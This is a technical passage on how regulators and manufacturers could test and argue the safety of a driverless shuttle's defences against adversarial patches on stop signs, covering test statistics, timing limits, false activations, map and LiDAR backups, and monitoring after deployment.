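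A fixed test for patches would also need many runs. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than a share p of patched signs, and the car made no mistakes, the number of approaches needed would be:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 5%, this is 59 approaches without a failure, and for 1% it is 299. The result would hold only for the tested mix of patches, signs, speeds and lighting. Simulation would be faster than so many road tests, but the regulator would have to trust that the simulated patches match how real ones appear in camera images.

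Latency is better suited to a fixed test. If the software limits the number of boxes and tracks, the tester doesn't need to find the best attack. They can fill every list to its limit with artificial objects, switch on all the defences and measure how long the car takes to start braking for a real obstacle. The same test would work for any detector, and manufacturers could prepare for it only by making the system faster or lowering the limits. Lower limits make the car ignore real objects, so the tester would also have to check that the car still detects everything relevant on a busy street.

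A small fixed test for wrong results could at least exclude cars that fail against well-known patches. The regulator would also have to require independent experts to attack the manufacturer's actual network with full knowledge of the defence. It could check who carried out the attacks, how much access they had and whether the manufacturer repeated the work after each relevant software update. This requirement would not produce a single score for comparing cars, but it would be harder to pass by training on a published set of patches.

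Under the UN rules, authorities may carry out confirmatory tests of their own, and the draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows scenarios at or beyond the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. An authority could therefore test a system with a patched sign or an overloaded tracker without waiting for an amendment, but it is not obliged to. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Its list of topics includes remote assistance, connectivity and the requirements for safety cases, but not attacks on perception.

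## How could a manufacturer argue that a defence is safe enough to deploy?

A manufacturer can argue convincingly that a defence finishes on time and rarely disturbs ordinary driving, but not that it stops every attack. Its safety case (the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use) should therefore hold even when the defence misses a patch.

A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs at up to 40 km/h on a fixed city route. It has a map, a LiDAR sensor and a forward camera that delivers 20 frames per second. Like AdROD-II, its defence generates new detectors when a tracked stop sign suddenly vanishes, to find the sign again. The manufacturer allows at most two new detectors per frame, because two take 49 milliseconds on the board that Wu and colleagues used and a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.

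| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers the relevant threats | A hazard analysis that includes attackers | A threat nobody listed |
| The shuttle stops at patched signs | Adaptive attacks on its own network, then track tests | A patch nobody tried |
| Results arrive on time | Caps on work, and timing on the target chip with all programs running | Competition for shared memory |
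| The defence adds no unacceptable hazard | Counts of false activations in ordinary driving | New routes or weather |
| The shuttle stays safe if the defence fails or is late | Tests with deliberate failures | One cause that disables both defence and backup |
| The argument stays valid | New attacks after each update, and monitoring | Side effects of retraining |

### From a safe stop to a requirement per frame

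AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers build a safety case for a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template of claims that engineers complete with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence.

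Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to stop signs. They start with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. From this and the vehicle's braking distance, they derive three example requirements for the detector:

- It finds a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
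- It reports a stop sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The shuttle covers 80 metres in 7.2 seconds, or 144 frames, so the 95% requirement allows seven misses. Seven misses scattered over the approach would be harmless, but a patch can cause all seven in a row, and the shuttle then travels almost 4 metres without detecting the sign. The manufacturer should therefore also limit the longest run of misses at each distance when the shuttle is under attack.

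At 20 frames per second, false sign detections in 1% of frames would mean one every five seconds on average, so the planner has to wait for several detections before it brakes. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 14 hours. Errors tend to cluster, so the real rate would be higher.

Paterson and colleagues require the detector to cope with rain, fog, glare, changes in light, and partly hidden or damaged signs. Their list doesn't include adversarial patches, but adding them would fit the method, because under the 2021 guidance engineers should record and plan for incorrect inputs that arise from "adversarial behaviours".

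### Which attacks the case covers

Engineers can find relevant attacks by including malicious acts in an ordinary hazard analysis. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, did this for a self-driving golf cart. They went through the connections between its components and considered the possible causes and effects of missing or wrong data. For example, the camera image could disappear because the hardware failed or because someone tampered with the lens, and either could cause a needless emergency stop. They assumed an expert attacker who owns the same vehicle.

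This analysis shows that the shuttle's defence covers only a narrow range of attacks, so the safety case has to name other measures against false signs, signs hidden from the first frame and attacks on LiDAR, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Carmakers have some guidance on combining safety and security. The British specification PAS 11281 recommends how to manage security risks that could make a vehicle unsafe, although Bloomfield and colleagues expected the industry to find it challenging. Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, studied the needs of two large Swedish vehicle companies and described the state of the art in structured security arguments as rather immature.

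### What can failure-free tests show?

If the shuttle makes n approaches to patched signs and stops every time, the formula for a regulator's patch test also gives an upper limit for its miss rate p at 95% confidence. For small miss rates, the limit is:

p ≈ 3/n

One miss in 300 approaches would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. The approaches have to be independent, so the 144 frames of one approach can't count as 144 trials.

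Claims about very rare events require far more testing. Bloomfield and colleagues put the fatality rate for human drivers at 2 to 3 per billion miles. To show that a vehicle's rate is below 3 per billion, a manufacturer would need about a billion miles without a death. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows that strong evidence of safety gathered before road testing can help. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful, cautious claims.

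These calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose the defence fails for 0.5% of all combinations of patch, angle and lighting. A manufacturer that tests 300 random combinations has a 22% chance of seeing no failures. If patches appeared at random, the shuttle would miss one patched sign in 200. But an attacker who finds one of the bad combinations can use it repeatedly, and the shuttle may miss the sign almost every time.

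This objection doesn't apply to a certificate, which covers every attack in its class, including those nobody has tried. Certification isn't practical here, though, because ObjectSeeker is far too slow and certifies few objects when the patch can lie over them.

A hard cap on computation also holds under attack. The shuttle runs at most two generated detectors, and TrackShield stays within its limit on comparisons, whatever the image. The cap supports the claim about time but not the claim that the shuttle finds the sign.

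The argument for an independent sensor still partly holds against an attacker, who has to fool both channels. However, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against multiplying the two channels' failure rates, for example by claiming one joint failure in 100,000 cases because the camera fails once in 100 and the backup once in 1,000. In experiments with conventional software, adding a separately developed version reduced failures by a factor of 10 to 100 on average, less than independence would predict, because different developers find the same cases difficult.

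LiDAR can't read a sign, so the map is the better second source for the shuttle. A patch doesn't change the map, and the shuttle can stop at every mapped stop sign whether or not the camera sees it. For permanent signs on a fixed route, the map is a stronger argument for safety than any result for the ensemble. With the map in place, the defence is needed mainly for new and temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

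### One false activation every 500 seconds

Suppose the defence wrongly activates in one frame out of 10,000. At 20 frames per second, that is 7.2 times an hour. A shuttle that runs ten hours a day would have about 26,000 false activations a year. If someone attacks it once a year, nearly every activation is false, even if the defence never misses an attack.

Measured rates for other monitors suggest that one in 10,000 is ambitious. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests a monitor for driving decisions that triggered falsely 0.341 times per minute in ordinary driving, or about 20 times an hour, though this rate is based on only two triggers in less than six minutes of data. On motorway recordings from another dataset, the same version triggered 7.5 times per minute, partly because it checked for a yellow centre line that those roads didn't have.

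Filtering over time reduced the false alarms of *LSRE* (2025), another monitor, from 8.29% of frames to 0.98% in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. The filtered rate is still about 100 times the rate assumed for the shuttle. But several false alarms in a row may cause only one reaction, so *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts each run of alarms as one event. Developers should report both the percentage of frames with false alarms and the number of false alarm events.

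False activations use little computing time on average. If each lasts one second, the ensemble runs for 0.2% of the trip. The capacity reserved for it is a bigger burden, at 34 milliseconds per frame on a board like the one Wu and colleagues used.

An activation doesn't have to make the shuttle brake. But if one in 100 causes a needless stop, each shuttle stops needlessly about once every 14 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 makes 720 needless stops a day.

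Paterson and colleagues treat false stops as a hazard because the vehicle behind may hit the one that stops. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in the US in 2019, but that total includes every cause. Automotive Fleet reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, predicted more rear-end collisions under the new US rule on automatic emergency braking, which the group wanted changed.

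Automatic emergency braking appears to prevent many rear-end crashes. Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports a 52% reduction for equipped cars built between 2021 and 2023. The figure doesn't isolate crashes caused by false braking. It also covers systems that react to obstacles, so it is weak evidence about a shuttle that stops for a sign that isn't there.

The manufacturer can still calculate how much time the driver behind would have. Suppose both vehicles travel at 40 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind can brake at 7 m/s². If the shuttle also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver has to react within 1.0 second. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the driver has 2.8 seconds. But the gentle stop takes 31 metres, so the shuttle can do it only if it finds the sign early.

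The 3/n rule works much better for false alarms than for attacks, because nobody chooses ordinary traffic to defeat the defence. To claim fewer than one needless stop per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 3,000 hours of representative driving without a needless stop. A hundred shuttles running ten hours a day would collect these hours in three days. Hawkins and colleagues describe a safe way to collect them, called shadow deployment, in which the new software runs on real roads while a proven system controls the vehicle.

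### Keeping the defence from disturbing other software

AMLAS gives the example of a vehicle control loop whose worst-case execution time must stay within its limit in every scenario. If the shuttle's chip were twice as fast as the test board, the detector and two generated detectors would take 25 milliseconds. But in the parked-vehicle test described earlier, display tools and extra cameras more than doubled one driving model's latency. A similar slowdown would raise the shuttle's processing time to more than 50 milliseconds, and the shuttle would process images more slowly than its camera supplied them.

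Safety engineers call the required protection "freedom from interference". *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots, describes one way to provide it. When the computer starts, each group of programs gets its own processor cores, memory regions and devices, and these assignments never change. In the paper's measurements, this isolation made the timing of a fast control loop much more regular.

Graphics processors are harder to divide. Existing tools can split the computing units, but assigning memory channels is difficult because it depends on NVIDIA's proprietary hardware and drivers (*SGDRC*, 2024). The ensemble could therefore slow the ordinary detector by competing for memory, even if each has its own computing units. *GCAPS* (2024) lets urgent programs interrupt less urgent ones on an NVIDIA graphics processor and provides a method for calculating the programs' worst-case response times. The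 shuttle could use it to give its ordinary detector priority over the ensemble.

The planner should also get the ordinary detector's result without waiting for the ensemble. If the ensemble hasn't finished when the next frame arrives, a timer stops it and the shuttle switches to its safe response.

### What the shuttle does when the defence fails

Wu and colleagues point out that when AdROD-II fails to recover a lost object, its warning can mean either a successful attack or a false activation. If the shuttle drove on after the warning, it would be unprotected against the most effective patches. It would be safer to treat the sign as still there and stop at the line, provided the detector had found the sign clearly in, say, ten earlier frames. The shuttle would then occasionally stop when it didn't need to.

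Slowing down before junctions gives the defence more time. Suppose the sign vanishes 12 metres before the stop line and the shuttle hasn't yet confirmed it. AdROD-II waits for three missed frames, and the planner may need three new detections. Together, these steps take 0.3 seconds.

| Speed | Time left before braking at 7 m/s² | Time left after 0.21 s for camera, planning and brakes |
|---|---|---|
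| 40 km/h | 0.29 s | 0.08 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.85 s | 0.64 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.76 s | 1.55 s |

The defence is too slow at 40 km/h, however well it detects the sign, but at 30 km/h it has about twice the time it needs. Driving the last 50 metres before each junction at 30 instead of 40 km/h adds 1.5 seconds, which seems better than fitting a larger chip.

If the shuttle still misses the sign, a simpler backup channel can reduce the danger. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a conventional LiDAR algorithm to check for obstacles that a neural network has missed, and takes corrective action if one is on a collision course. The backup runs in 40 milliseconds on one CPU core of a Jetson Xavier, so it doesn't compete with the detector for the GPU.

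Engineers can state what this backup is able to detect, which they can't do for a neural network. In a simplified example from the paper, the algorithm always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ a·x + b

The constants a and b depend on the LiDAR sensor. For example, with a = 0.004 and b = 2 centimetres, the backup finds every obstacle at least 10 centimetres high within 20 metres. If the total reaction time is 0.3 seconds, a vehicle can stop within those 20 metres from 53 km/h on a dry road and 46 km/h on a wet one. The shuttle's limit of 40 km/h is below both speeds.

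The backup doesn't classify objects, so it can't recognise a stop sign. It would brake for a car crossing the shuttle's path, but perhaps too late. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a different last-resort brake for such crossings. That brake activated in 76% of 34,663 avoidable collisions and in 1.1% of runs where braking was unnecessary.

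Attackers can target LiDAR too. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined motorway scenarios in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The safety case therefore shouldn't assume the backup will withstand an attacker who targets both sensors.

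Where the shuttle stops also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger an emergency stop in the middle of a junction. In their tests, a single mistaken brake signal forced the golf cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again, and they proposed that it react only to several signals in a row. The shuttle could slow at the first warning and, if the warning persists, either stop before the junction or clear it and pull over.

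### Keeping the argument valid

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring runs while the vehicle is driving and checks whether the network still meets its requirements. Offline monitoring checks whether those requirements are still appropriate, for example after someone publishes a new kind of adversarial patch.

Every retrained network also needs new security tests. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises this. Retraining can introduce new errors even when overall accuracy improves. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in internet traffic, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right.

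Retraining a sign detector could make it vulnerable to an adversarial patch that the previous version resisted. The manufacturer should therefore keep every patch that has ever worked and test each release against all of them, as well as against new attacks.

### Should ordinary errors come first?

Many engineers would rather use scarce computing power to address ordinary perception errors. *Perception Simplex* lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, none of which involved an attack. In three, the vehicle failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored her. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some practitioners doubted that attackers existed or had never encountered the threat.

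The decision depends on how many errors attacks cause compared with ordinary failures. As a rough example, suppose a fleet passes 100,000 stop signs a day and misses one a day through ordinary errors, or 365 a year. An attacker then puts a patch on a sign that 200 shuttles pass each day, and 30% of them miss it, causing 60 misses a day. The patch would have to stay up for about six days a year to cause as many misses as ordinary errors do. If the operator notices it within hours, ordinary errors are clearly the larger problem.

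Some missed signs are more dangerous than others, and an attacker can choose the junction with the fastest cross traffic and reuse an adversarial patch wherever vehicles run the same network. Past crash records are also weak evidence about attacks on future fleets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Principles for the security of machine learning* that designers can't assure people that a system is safe without understanding and mitigating the weaknesses that such attacks exploit.

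The manufacturer can avoid much of the conflict by starting with measures that help against both problems. The map and the slower approach also help when glare or dirt hides a sign, and the LiDAR backup finds obstacles that the network misses for any reason. The ensemble is harder to justify because Wu and colleagues measured how well it recovers signs only under attack. It starts whenever a tracked sign vanishes, so it might also recover signs lost to glare. If shadow deployment showed that it rarely does, the manufacturer would do better to use those 34 milliseconds per frame for a more accurate detector.
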